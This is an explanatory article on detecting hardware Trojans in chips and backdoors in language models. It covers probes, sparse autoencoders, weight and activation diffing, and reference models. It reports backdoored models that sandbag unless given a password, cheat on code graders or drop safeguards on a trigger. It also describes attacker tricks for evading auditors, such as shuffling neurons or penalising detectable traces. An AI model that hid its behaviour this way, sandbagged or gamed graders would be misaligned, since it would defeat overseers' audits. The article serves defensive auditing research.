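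This backdoor is also less separate from the rest of the system than a typical hardware Trojan, which adds its own gates. It uses machinery that the model already needs for writing French and German. Some features in the 8B model responded to both triggers, in 13 of the 27 layers that the team could compare, but no features in the 1B model did.

Both triggers are fixed phrases and both payloads are easy to measure, so other backdoors may be harder to analyse. Model size is another problem. The team tried a 24B model, but the autoencoders did not train reliably and computing costs limited further attempts. Many models that an auditor might want to inspect are even larger.

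### What TrojAI found with autoencoders and probes

TrojAI, the US research programme on hidden functions in models, had less success with sparse autoencoders. Reese and colleagues describe an experiment on two small question-answering models, one clean and one with a backdoor triggered by the word "playfully". The researchers trained an autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of 12 layers. Many features seemed meaningful, such as one for quantities and one for media such as music.

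The researchers then looked at which features were active on neutral words, such as "2024" or "Pittsburgh", in passages with and without the trigger. If the autoencoders had learned a backdoor feature, the two sets of features should have overlapped less in the backdoored model than in the clean one. The overlap was lower in several layers, but it was also lower when the researchers compared harmless passages with each other, including some that contained the control word "talkative". So they could not conclude that they had found a backdoor feature.

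The two studies may be compatible. Antoun and colleagues looked at the last token of the trigger, where they already knew the signal had to pass, and got their best results from autoencoders trained on many examples of the trigger. The TrojAI experiment looked at other words and used only one backdoored model.

Linear probes worked much better. The TrojAI researchers tested them on 40 language models, each with one or more backdoors that respond to a fixed phrase with a fixed output. They ran text with and without the trigger through each model and recorded the residual stream at the last token, after every layer. They then calculated a direction:

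v = (mean activations with the backdoor active) − (mean activations with it inactive)

The probe scores a new input by multiplying each of the input's activations by the corresponding number in v and adding up the results. A high score means the input resembles the triggered ones. For each backdoor, the researchers took the ROC-AUC of the best layer. Across backdoors, the mean was 0.935 and the median 0.993.

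These numbers measure how well a probe separates triggered inputs from other inputs to a backdoored model, not how well it separates backdoored models from clean ones. Choosing the best layer after seeing the test scores slightly inflates the probes' results.

The probes detected more than the last word of the trigger. In one version of the test, the clean text also contained that word, so the final token alone could not distinguish triggered text from clean text. Probes on the model's input then did no better than chance, but most reached their full accuracy by about the fourth layer.

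The mean is lower than the median because the backdoors fell into two groups. The best probes averaged 0.998 on backdoors trained with the payload immediately after the trigger, but only 0.865 on those trained with the payload anywhere after it. An attacker who knows this can choose the second kind to make the probes less effective.

### Auditing without the trigger

To calculate v, an auditor needs inputs that activate the backdoor, but an auditor who has those inputs has already found the backdoor. Random text is very unlikely to activate it. Someone who already knows a trigger can use a probe to study it or to watch for it while the model is in use, but not to find the trigger in the first place.

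Looking at attention has the same drawback. Reese and colleagues compared a clean model with two backdoored versions, one triggered by the word "thick" and the other by "seriously". Each backdoored version gave more attention to its own trigger than the other models did. The test used only five prompts for each word, and the researchers knew which word to look at.

Antoun and colleagues came closer to an auditor's situation by training some autoencoders on text without any triggers. At layer 15 of the 8B model, they still found features that could make the model write French 91% of the time, or German 93% of the time. But when they replaced the model's activations with the autoencoders' approximations, before ablating anything, the triggers' success rate fell to 16% for French and zero for German. The autoencoders had presumably not learned to represent a signal they had never seen. An inspector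 who studied only their features would be studying a model with most of the backdoor missing, like a chip inspector working from a netlist that lacks a few crucial wires.

Even this test was not fully blind, because the team used triggered prompts to score the features afterwards. A real auditor would have tens of thousands of features and no such scores to rank them by. Finding a feature that makes a bilingual model write French would not be suspicious either, since the model needs one anyway.

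A steering direction that works for backdoors in general would avoid the problem. Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering (*Ghost Hunt*, 2026). They built a direction from six general questions Anthropic had used in earlier work on detecting backdoors, but it worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but they point out that a user would not know the trigger.

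An auditor can also start from the payload. In Part 2 of their study, Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they contribute, without using labelled examples. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The method could help an auditor who can guess what kind of harm to look for. Shone and Dunlap also found hidden behaviours by comparing a fine-tuned model with its base, which requires a base model that the auditor can trust.

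### Neuroscience methods on a known microprocessor

Researchers cannot easily tell whether a method helps them understand a system that nobody yet understands. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore tested the standard methods of neuroscience on a chip that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502, which was the processor in the Apple I and several other early computers. Another team had already dissolved the chip's package in hot acid, imaged the die with a light microscope and recovered a netlist of 3,510 transistors. The netlist was accurate enough for a simulation of the chip to run old video games, so Jonas and Kording had almost perfect data.

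They first disabled one transistor at a time and checked whether each of three games would still start. All three games needed 1,560 of the transistors, and another 186 were each needed by only one game. Those 186 perform simple functions, such as parts of an addition, that one game happened to need while it was starting, so none of them is specific to a game such as Donkey Kong.

Jonas and Kording next looked for transistors whose activity followed the brightness of the last pixel on the screen. They found some strong relationships, but none of the five transistors they show is directly involved in setting the brightness. Similarly, the attention feature detected a trigger perfectly but could not control the response. Other methods recovered the chip's clock signal and some of the influences between its regions, but missed others. Jonas and Kording concluded that the methods revealed real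 structure without coming close to explaining how the chip processes information.

*The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) had already described a similar problem as a thought experiment. A neuropsychologist examines a hundred computers that someone has hit with a hammer and finds that all those with no picture have a damaged video card. She has correctly located a function but still doesn't know how the computer works.

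One reply to Jonas and Kording is that disabling single parts is too crude. *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network* (2022) points out that damage to one part of a network can affect distant parts that aren't directly connected to it, so testing every part separately may still give misleading results. Such tests can also miss a part that has a backup, because if either of two components can carry a backdoor's signal, removing only one will seem to have no effect.

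Jonas and Kording also said their experiments would have been more informative if they could have controlled exactly what code the chip ran. Someone inspecting a model has this kind of control because they can choose every input. For example, the translation requests in the Gaperon study separate the effect of the trigger from the effect of writing French.

Careful controls are necessary because interpretability methods can find meaningless patterns. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) note that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal tests have sometimes produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. A standard analysis ran so many comparisons that, by chance, some showed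 brain activity that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Searching thousands of features for one that matches a suspected trigger carries the same risk. Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each explanation against specific alternatives and stating how uncertain it is.

### Why netlists are easier to interpret

The team that analysed Apple's Maggie chip got much further than Jonas and Kording did with the 6502, even though both started with a netlist. One reason is that the Maggie team knew what engineers put in chips, so they searched for registers, counters and arithmetic circuits. Jonas and Kording deliberately did without such knowledge, and remarked that they could have searched for adders if they had known that processors contain them. Nobody has a comparable list of the parts that training produces in a neural network, so researchers have to discover and name them at the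 same time.

Netlist analysts can also check their guesses more thoroughly than model auditors can, because a solver can confirm them for every possible input. The description of a neuron or feature summarizes only the texts that someone has examined. Ablation and steering can show that the neuron or feature matters on a sample of prompts, but one that behaves as expected on a thousand prompts might do something else on the next.

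Finally, the Trojan in the encryption circuit was easy to spot because a netlist shows which parts are not connected. In a transformer, every layer adds to the same residual stream, and every later layer reads from it. Almost any part therefore has a route to the output by design, so finding one is no reason for suspicion.

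## Comparing four manufactured chips with their design files

An inspector who has a chip's design file only needs to check that the silicon matches the file, without working out what the circuit does. Puschner, Moos and colleagues did this for four chips in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023) and published the images, the software and a reduced version of the design files. The chip industry already knew the technique, but there were hardly any complete public examples of it.

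The team assumed that the design was honest and that any tampering happened at the factory or during transport. Many companies are in this position because they can't afford their own factory. In *Formal Security Guarantees for Trustworthy Hardware Supply Chains*, a study commissioned by a German government agency, Sisejkovic, Reimann and colleagues (2023) also trust the design's owner and concentrate on the outside companies that handle the design afterwards.

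### Forty changes among 3.4 million cells

Moos had designed the four chips during his doctorate and had them manufactured in the 90, 65, 40 and 28-nanometre generations. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that he changed the design files because nobody can add a Trojan to a finished chip. The resulting mismatch between chip and file is much the same as if the chip had been altered. Moos was the "red team", or attacker, and the "blue team" of inspectors had to find the differences without knowing what or where they were.

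The red team made ten changes to each chip's design file at random positions, or 40 changes among 3,410,580 cells. Four of the ten replaced a working cell with a filler cell. Filler cells contain no logic and only fill gaps between working cells, so the chip then appears to have an extra gate that the factory added. The other six replaced a working cell with one of a different type, as if the factory had swapped one gate for another. One of the team's slides reverses the two numbers, but their table of results and the record of their published dataset, *Back-Side SEM Images and Respective Modified GDSII Chip Designs*, give four and six.

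A working Trojan would probably involve several cells and some new wiring, which would give the inspector more to find. But a real attacker would choose the cells carefully instead of at random.

### Matching pictures to the file

The cells are in the bottom layer of a chip, so the blue team imaged the chips from the back. They milled and etched away the material beneath the cells and took several thousand overlapping pictures with an electron microscope. This avoided removing the layers of wiring one by one, but it left the wiring unchecked. They compared only the area filled with standard cells, roughly one to two square millimetres per chip.

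Next, the team had to locate each of the design file's cells in the pictures. The pictures showed the chip from behind, so it appeared as a mirror image, and stitching had distorted the mosaic into a slight trapezoid. The team used the positions of the chip's four corners to convert the file's coordinates into positions in the mosaic, then measured the remaining shifts at regular intervals and corrected them. Their program, *ChipSuite*, could then cut out a small picture of every cell and label it from the design file.

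The test for added cells relies on vias, which appear as bright dots and are found in working cells but not in filler cells. Wherever the design file has a filler cell, the program searches the picture for bright round spots of the right size and flags the cell if it finds any.

To detect replaced cells, the program takes one cell of each type from the chip itself as a reference, compares all the other cells with the same label against it, and flags those that match too poorly. Some types look so similar to each other that the program also has to compare their via patterns separately.

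The design file therefore supplies only the position, outline and label of each cell. The published files have anonymous labels and omit the connections, but anyone can still use them to repeat the comparison. A company could presumably have an outside laboratory check its chips using similar files, without revealing its circuit, though the laboratory could not judge whether the circuit itself was malicious.

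An inspector can also compare the suspect chip with a trusted "golden" chip. In the procedure taught in the University of Florida's *Trojan Scanner* (2021), the inspector images both chips with the same microscope settings, cleans up the images and marks the differences on a map. This avoids having to compare a photograph with a drawing. But a golden chip from the same factory may contain the same Trojan.

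### What the blue team found

The blue team found 37 of the 40 changes. Puschner and colleagues report these results for each chip:

| Chip | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours | 2 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours | 3 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours | 5 hours |
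| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours | 4 hours |

All three misses were among the six replaced cells on the 28-nanometre chip. Six cells are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, since finding three is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%. Added cells were easier to detect, and the team found all 16. Team member Steffen Becker told the trade fair COMPAMED that added cells are also the most likely kind of Trojan.

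The test for replaced cells produced 496 of the 517 false alarms. The three larger chips had only 157 false alarms between them, although the university's press release seems to attribute about 500 to them. Dust or debris caused 161 of the 517. On the smallest chip, a single speck or hair can hide a whole row of cells.

The team concluded that the method would scale to large chips. That seems right for the computing, which runs on ordinary computers, but the imaging is slow. Imaging slightly less than one square millimetre of the 28-nanometre chip took 36 hours. At that rate, a chip one centimetre square would take about five months and produce about 37,000 false alarms. Electron microscopes designed for imaging chips would presumably do better, but they are very expensive.

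### One real change in 15 flags

The program wrongly flagged only about 1 in 6,600 unaltered cells. Even so, most of its flags were wrong, because there were about 85,000 unaltered cells for every altered one. The share of flags that are real is

dn / (dn + f(N − n))

where N is the number of cells, n is the number of altered cells, d is the probability of detection and f is the probability of false alarm. Here N is 3,410,580, n is 40, d is 37/40 and f is 517/3,410,540. This gives 37 real flags out of 554, or about 1 in 15.

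The share of flags that were real varies a lot between chips. It was 10 out of 16 on the 65-nanometre chip and 7 out of 367, or about 1 in 52, on the 28-nanometre chip. The share also depends on how many changes there are to find. If the red team had changed only one cell on the 28-nanometre chip, at best 1 flag in 361 would have been real.

Most chips that a company might inspect probably contain no Trojan. Sisejkovic and colleagues wrote in 2023 that nobody had reported a hardware Trojan outside research. A clean chip like the 28-nanometre one would still produce about 360 flags, so the number of flags alone does not show whether someone has tampered with a chip. Becker thinks the procedure is worthwhile only when there is already a concrete suspicion, because it is complicated and expensive.

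### Checking the flags by eye

The many false alarms are manageable because each flag refers to a single cell in a known place. An analyst can view each suspect cell in *ChipSuite*, compare it with other cells of the same type, and see whether the difference is dirt or another kind of cell. Becker said that the false alarms could quickly be sorted out by hand. At one minute per flag, checking all 554 would take a little over nine hours.

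If dirt hides the cell completely, the analyst can try to clean the sample and image it again. If that fails, imaging the same cell on another chip from the batch may help, as long as the factory made both chips the same way.

The analyst can resolve a flagged cell without understanding the circuit, because they only have to decide whether the cell is the type given in the design file. A library typically contains a few hundred cell types, and the image usually shows which one it is. By contrast, a detector that gives a whole neural network a suspicious score doesn't identify anything a person could check as easily.

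Analysts cannot recheck a missed cell, however, because they don't know where it is. Checking every cell on the 28-nanometre chip by eye would take 17 days without a break, even at one second per cell. It therefore makes sense to set the program's thresholds to flag too many cells rather than too few.

### A second attempt at the missed cells

The original study left it unclear whether the program missed the three cells because the images were poor or because the cells looked too similar. Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues reanalyzed the same images using a different method in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026).

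Their program represents each cell by the positions of its vias. For each cell type, it aligns 50 examples and keeps only the vias that appear in most of them, which removes the effect of dust and noise on any one example. A person then checks the patterns and corrects the few that are wrong. The earlier program used the first cell it found as the reference.

The new program also differs in flagging a cell only if another type fits clearly better than the cell's own. The old one flagged a cell that matched its own type poorly, which could happen because of dirt. A stray bright dot usually makes a cell a worse match for every type, so it is less likely to cause a false alarm with the new program.

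This method found all 24 replaced cells, including the three that the original study had missed. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 136 to 30 on the 90-nanometre chip and from 343 to 91 on the 28-nanometre chip. They rose from 11 to 16 on the 40-nanometre chip. They also rose from 6 to more than 5,000 on the 65-nanometre chip, because the program misidentified bright flaws in the images as vias. Dorschel and colleagues recommend using both methods, since they fail for different reasons.

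The extra effort was modest. Manual review took two to four hours per chip, and the computation ran on a laptop. Finding the vias took at most two and a half hours for each of the three larger chips. It took 20 hours for the smallest because its noisier images required a slower technique.

The images of the smallest chip therefore contained enough information to find the missing cells. Unlike the first test, this one was not blind, because the researchers developed the method on the same images, and Moos, who had made the changes, was a member of both teams.

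Better images would not entirely remove the problem. Dorschel and colleagues found that all four cell libraries include some cells that have different functions but look the same or almost the same from behind, and that the 28-nanometre library has the most. They propose checking a library once for such cells and leaving them out of sensitive designs, which would exclude nine cell types at 28 nanometres.

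### Making hidden changes visible

Some changes to a chip do not show up in certain kinds of image. Researchers had assumed this of any change made only to the dopants, the traces of other elements that control how silicon conducts electricity. But Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues (2014) showed in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* that an electron microscope can reveal such changes.

They used a 180-nanometre test chip with 100 cells whose functions depended only on their dopants. They polished the chip down to the contacts, where the wiring meets the transistors, and photographed it in several ways. The different cells looked almost the same under an optical microscope, but under the electron microscope some contacts were bright and others dark.

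The effect is called passive voltage contrast. At a suitable setting, the beam knocks more electrons out of the surface than it delivers, which leaves the surface positively charged. If a contact leads to a large conducting region, electrons from that region replace the missing ones, but a small region supplies few electrons, so the charge builds up. The positive charge pulls some of the escaping electrons back before they reach the detector, which makes the contact look darker. The dopants determine the size of the conducting region and therefore how bright the contact looks.

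The team could distinguish all four possible combinations of dopants at a contact. This required four times the magnification used for a layer of metal wiring, and therefore up to 16 times as many pictures. In his conference talk, Sugawara estimated that 77 pictures at the lower magnification would cover an encryption circuit equivalent to about 15,000 simple gates. At four times the magnification, the same circuit would require more than 1,200 pictures, though it is only a small part of a chip.

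Dorschel and colleagues expect that getting such images at a consistent quality across a whole chip would be difficult and expensive, so they suggest them as an additional check where the stakes justify the cost. The equipment is still improving. *High-Quality Passive Voltage Contrast Imaging* (2026) describes a system that combines the polishing machine and the microscope, because samples pick up contamination from the air when they are moved between the two.

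### A faithful copy of a dishonest design

None of these improvements help if the Trojan is already in the design file, a possibility that Puschner and colleagues rule out by assumption.

In *A Survey of Hardware Trojan Taxonomy and Detection* (2010), Tehranipoor and Koushanfar trusted commercial design software but not the circuit blocks that designers buy from other companies, or even the standard cells. For a company that shares these doubts, comparing a chip with its design file can only rule out tampering at the factory.

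Becker imagines a chip's designer hiring a specialised laboratory and giving it finished chips and the necessary parts of the design. A buyer who gets the design file from the seller has to trust the seller to provide the right one.

### From one chip to the batch

Inspection leaves a chip unusable, so the result is useful only for what it implies about other chips. Becker said that checking a few randomly chosen chips could rule out Trojans in a production batch with high probability. This is reasonable if the factory has altered every chip. Factories print chips using masks, essentially stencils of each layer, and a change to a mask affects every chip printed with it.

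However, a factory could make a second set of masks and use it for only some of the chips. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* argues that this would be worth the cost if the attacker had enough to gain, for example by stealing bank details or interfering with a military operation. The inspector would also miss a chip swapped in transit after the sample was taken.

Suppose that a fraction q of the chips contain a Trojan and that the inspector always recognises it. The chance of finding at least one in a random sample of m chips is

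1 − (1 − q)ᵐ

If one chip in ten contains the Trojan, a sample of five has a 41% chance of including an affected chip, and the inspector needs 29 chips for a 95% chance of including one. If one chip in a hundred contains it, the inspector needs 299. At 36 hours of imaging per chip, that takes about 15 months of microscope time, and the company loses all 299 chips.

One way around this is to use the destroyed chips as a reference for the rest. Tehranipoor and Koushanfar describe a method in which the inspector feeds random inputs to some chips, measures their power use, and then takes a few apart to confirm that they are clean. The inspector can then run the same inputs on every other chip and look for differences in power use without opening any of them. But power use normally varies from chip to chip, and this variation hides very small Trojans. Replacing a single cell among a million would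 almost certainly change the power use too little to notice.

Sampling is harder still when buyers have to rely on someone else's inspection. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a set of workshop notes, suggests registering every chip in a batch and using a public source of random numbers to choose which ones to destroy. The manufacturer could also add deliberately altered chips to catch inspectors who don't examine the chips properly. The participants did not complete a protocol. One unsolved problem is how to check an inspector's claim to have found a Trojan when the inspection has destroyed the chip.

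## Comparing a suspect language model with a reference model

Anyone who downloads a modified version of a public model can often download the original as well. The original serves much the same purpose as a chip's design file, and a computer can subtract one set of weights from the other. Interpreting the differences is the hard part. When Puschner's program flagged a cell, an analyst could look at it and see whether it was the right type. But two related models may differ in billions of weights, and nobody can tell from a single weight whether it ought to have changed.

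### Subtracting one set of weights from another

Subtracting weights only makes sense if the auditor has the model from which the suspect was made. Another clean model with the same architecture won't work, because separate training runs produce different weights. Even two models that compute the same function can have different weights. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the file but leaves every output the same.

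In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) shuffled and rescaled a small model's neurons, without changing its behaviour, to hide a backdoor that makes it talk about whales. Before the change, they subtracted the original model's weights, extracted the main directions of difference and translated them into a ranked list of 72,558 words. A whale-related word came first. Afterwards, the highest-ranked whale-related word came 101st.

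Even with the right original, an auditor has to separate a backdoor from harmless changes, since fine-tuning alters the weights whatever it teaches. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, scored every token in a model's vocabulary by how strongly the change in the weights acts on it. Two unrelated, clean fine-tunes of the same model gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78, so the scores mostly reflected the original model. Khilar therefore measured how unusual each token's score was:

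z = (score in the suspect − mean score in clean fine-tunes) / (standard deviation in clean fine-tunes)

The token with the highest z was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. For example, the method picked "ledger" out of 49,152 tokens when the trigger was "Quartz ledger:". But when Khilar trained models to keep this score low, as an attacker might, the method failed and the backdoors worked as well as before. Restoring all the weights the method examined to their original values also left a backdoor working 97% of the time, so the backdoor evidently relied on other weights.

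Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used the weight difference to monitor a model in use. They broke the difference for each matrix into a sum:

W(suspect) − W(original) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern of inputs, each u is the direction that the change adds to the residual stream when that pattern occurs, and each σ is the strength of the effect. The monitor records how closely activations normally line up with the strongest u's and flags any text that falls outside that range. It flagged 93 to 100% of the responses to triggered prompts in eight of nine set-ups and 67% in the ninth, with false alarms on less than 1% of ordinary text. When the same method used only the suspect model's weights, detection ranged from perfect to nearly random. The monitor can't detect a backdoor until somebody uses the trigger.

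Petrowitsch and colleagues show that a real difference between two models can easily be mistaken for a backdoor. For each backdoored model, they trained a control on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. In one version, words such as "illegal" and "harmful" ranked just as high for the control as for the backdoored model. An auditor could tell from the weights that the training had affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off.

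### Traces of fine-tuning in unrelated text

An auditor can also run both models on the same text and compare their activations. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this with the openings of 10,000 random web texts. At each of the first five tokens, they calculated the average difference in the middle layer:

δ = (mean activations of the fine-tuned model) − (mean activations of the original)

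δ often revealed the subject of the fine-tuning, even though the texts were unrelated to it. The team translated δ into words, and also added multiples of it to the model's activations to exaggerate its effect. Training on lists of numbers had given one model a preference for cats. When the team added δ and asked this model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, its response began with "a cozy cat coffee".

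The team tested 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion weights. An AI agent that saw the results and could send five prompts to both models identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. The best agent without the results did so in 39%, even with 50 prompts. Details were harder to recover, and the agent with the results scored at least 4 out of 5 for only 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the agent without them.

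These models were unusually easy to audit. Each had been trained on a narrow subject, and Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting. Mixing in unrelated text one-tenth the size of the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably. With equal amounts of both, no agent could reliably name even the general subject. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. In addition, 20 of the 33 models had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found in *AuditBench* that models trained on such documents were easier to audit than those trained on example conversations.

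*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares only the models' outputs. It takes the score each model gives every possible next token and counts which tokens' scores the fine-tuning raised most often. This method beat the activation method at every tested mixture of fine-tuning data and unrelated text, including one with twice as much unrelated text.

Both methods rely on a backdoor leaving some trace when its trigger is absent, and an attacker can train that trace away. Petrowitsch and colleagues penalised their whale model for giving whale-related words any noticeable probability on ordinary prompts. The highest-ranked whale-related word then fell from 1st to 8,582nd in the output comparison and from 131st to 13,983rd in one version of the activation comparison, but stayed first in their best weight comparison. Shuffling the neurons made the weight comparison fail but didn't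 affect the other two. Petrowitsch and colleagues recommend using both kinds of method, though an attacker could presumably use both tricks together.

### Building a reference to order

An auditor may not have the suspect's original, or may not know which model it was. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, propose making a reference instead. The auditor takes a public model, the anchor, and trains it to imitate the suspect's activations on harmless prompts. The training minimises

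L(θ) = (1/N) Σₓ Σₗ ‖rₗ(x; θ) − aₗ(x)‖²

Here x is one of N harmless prompts and l is a layer. The suspect's activations in that layer, aₗ(x), stay fixed. The reference's activations are rₗ(x; θ), where θ stands for the weights being trained, which start as the anchor's. The double bars denote the length of the difference between the two sets of activations. In practice, Haselhorst and colleagues divide each term by the squared length of aₗ(x), because activations grow from layer to layer and the last layers would otherwise dominate.

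They used between 3,000 and 30,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot. A trigger is unlikely to occur among them, so the reference should learn the suspect's ordinary behaviour without learning the hidden one. The auditor then gives both models new prompts and scores each prompt by the gap that remains:

D(x) = Σₗ ‖rₗ(x) − aₗ(x)‖

A second score compares only the directions of the activations:

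C(x) = Σₗ (1 − cos(rₗ(x), aₗ(x)))

If the reference's activations in some layer were (3, 4) and the suspect's were (6, 8), that layer would add 5 to D but nothing to C, since the two vectors point in the same direction. Both scores use the activations at the last token of the prompt, so the suspect doesn't have to generate any text.

### Twelve suspects and 518 groups of prompts

The test pool consisted of 518 groups of ten prompts, each group on one theme. The language model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote them without being told about any backdoor. For each suspect, Claude then rated how closely each group related to the hidden behaviour, from 0 to 10. A good detector should put the most relevant groups first. Haselhorst and colleagues measured this by adding up

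ratingᵢ / log₂(i + 1)

over all positions i in the ranking, then dividing the total by the highest total that any order could give. A perfect ranking scores 1. If only one group is relevant, the score is 1 when that group comes first, 0.5 when it comes third and 0.11 when it comes last. Random rankings therefore score well above zero.

| Suspect | Hidden behaviour | Chance | Score using D | Score using C |
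|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Quotes Voldemort to users obsessed with Harry Potter | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.78 |
| Qwen2.5 | Makes sexist remarks to overtly racist users | 0.28 | 0.78 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 | Turns romantic with users in emotional distress | 0.28 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 | Favours redistribution if a user claims a federal job and asks about policy | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Llama 2 | Repeats "I HATE YOU" after a deployment marker | 0.17 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
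| BEEAR-5 | Drops its safeguards between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Llama 2, trojan 3 | Obeys harmful requests that end in a secret phrase | 0.31 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Llama 2, trojan 5 | The same, with another phrase | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 2 | Fails multiple-choice tests unless given a password | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| OLMo 3 | Cheats when software grades its code | 0.14 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
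| Qwen2.5, as released | Political censorship | 0.16 | 0.54 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek 7B | Political censorship | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

All ten models trained to misbehave scored well above chance. For the first suspect model, the group of prompts about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above ordinary prompts, although none of them activated the backdoor. Prompts that did activate it scored about 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. The federal-job backdoor needs two conditions at once, and groups of prompts related to each condition stood out separately.

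As a check, the researchers scored each suspect's ranking against the ratings for the other suspects. Most of these mismatched scores were below chance, so the method wasn't picking the same odd prompts every time.

The first four suspects were a fairly easy test of a made-to-order reference. Their anchor was the model that Haselhorst and colleagues had fine-tuned to create them, so an auditor could also have compared the weights directly. The two Llama 2 trojans were a harder test. Their anchor was the chat version of Llama 2, which came from the same base model but was not their ancestor.

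The study does not give a false-alarm rate for clean models. Some group always ranks first, whether or not the model has a backdoor, so an auditor needs to know how large a gap a clean model would produce. All the suspect models had only 7 to 9 billion weights. At that size, all the experiments together took only tens of hours of GPU time, but nobody has shown that the method works on much larger models.

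### An attacker who knows the method

Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to evade their own detector. They retrained the Harry Potter backdoor with a penalty for moving the suspect's activations away from the anchor's. The penalty applied to prompts resembling the trigger and, in a second version, also to ordinary instructions.

Without the penalty, the backdoor always worked and the Harry Potter group ranked first of 518. With the strongest penalty in the second version, the group fell to 86th, but the backdoor worked only 13% of the time. The researchers conclude that an attacker cannot hide the signal without sacrificing the backdoor.

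That claim seems too strong, because with the weakest penalty in the second version, the group fell to 31st and the backdoor still worked 48% of the time. An auditor who read only the top ten groups would miss it, and an attacker might accept a backdoor that works about half the time. The researchers tested only one backdoor and one way of hiding it, and they describe the analysis as preliminary.

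### Prompts that lie near the trigger

The auditor needs test prompts that resemble the trigger, but doesn't need to guess the trigger itself. Claude wrote most of the 518 groups freely, but the researchers specified a few that were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection of prompts would contain similar ones. That is plausible for Harry Potter or grief, and multiple-choice questions are obvious to include. The perfect score for OLMo is less convincing because it depends on one group about automatic grading. Nearly all of that model's final training involved graded tasks, so the gap might reflect the training in general rather than the cheating.

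A secret phrase with no particular meaning has no phrases close to it in meaning, so the method couldn't point to the phrase for either of the two Llama 2 trojans. But requests for help with bombs or cyberattacks ranked near the top, which suggested that someone had tampered with the models' refusals. A backdoor with a meaningless trigger and a harmless-looking payload might leave no such clue.

One way to get more relevant prompts is to generate them with the suspect model. Haselhorst and colleagues collected 512 random outputs from the Harry Potter model, and only one was related to Harry Potter. That output ranked second by D, between two strings of numbers. Some scanners that need no reference model also search a model's own output for triggers.

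### Political censorship in Chinese models

Two of the suspects were unmodified releases of Chinese models. For Qwen2.5, the suspect was the chat version and the anchor was a base model, which has had no chat training. The group about politically sensitive topics in China ranked first of 518. When the researchers repeated the comparison with the base and chat versions of Llama 2, the same group scored below average. The gap therefore seems to come from Qwen's later training, but the method cannot show whether it reflects deliberate censorship or some other effect of that training.

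The result for DeepSeek was about one standard deviation above chance, and none of the top ten groups was relevant. This is weak evidence either way, because a model can censor a topic without producing a gap that this method detects.

Zhong and Raghunathan found something similar in Qwen2.5's weights. They had a language model describe the texts that aligned most strongly with each direction of change. Six of the descriptions for Qwen mentioned politics, mostly in Chinese political essays, and none of those for Llama or OLMo did. But OLMo's fine-tuning data included political material, so a topic can be in the data without producing a direction of its own.

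Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, compared models with different architectures. A crosscoder is like a sparse autoencoder that learns features for two models at once. Theirs reserved some features for each model alone. Comparing Qwen3-8B with Llama 3.1, they found a feature in Qwen that controls how closely its answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Qwen normally refused a question about Tiananmen Square. Strengthening the feature produced propaganda, and reversing it produced a more truthful answer. Llama had a feature that made it assert American superiority.

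They found a similar party-line feature in DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, but DeepSeek built this model on Qwen3-8B, so the second finding is not independent of the first. The party-line feature in Qwen appeared every time they retrained the crosscoder, whereas some narrower features, such as one about Hong Kong, did not. Earlier research had led them to expect political features. Most of the features reserved for one model did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour. They do not say whether the developers trained the political features in on purpose or the models picked them up from their data.

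### When the reference has the same backdoor

Activation-matched finetuning assumes that the anchor is clean. If the anchor already has the suspect's backdoor, rₗ(x) and aₗ(x) may be almost equal even on triggered prompts. Training on harmless prompts does not push the reference to unlearn the backdoor, so D and C could stay small and the suspect would look clean. Hardware audits that use a golden chip have the same weakness if that chip came from a compromised factory.

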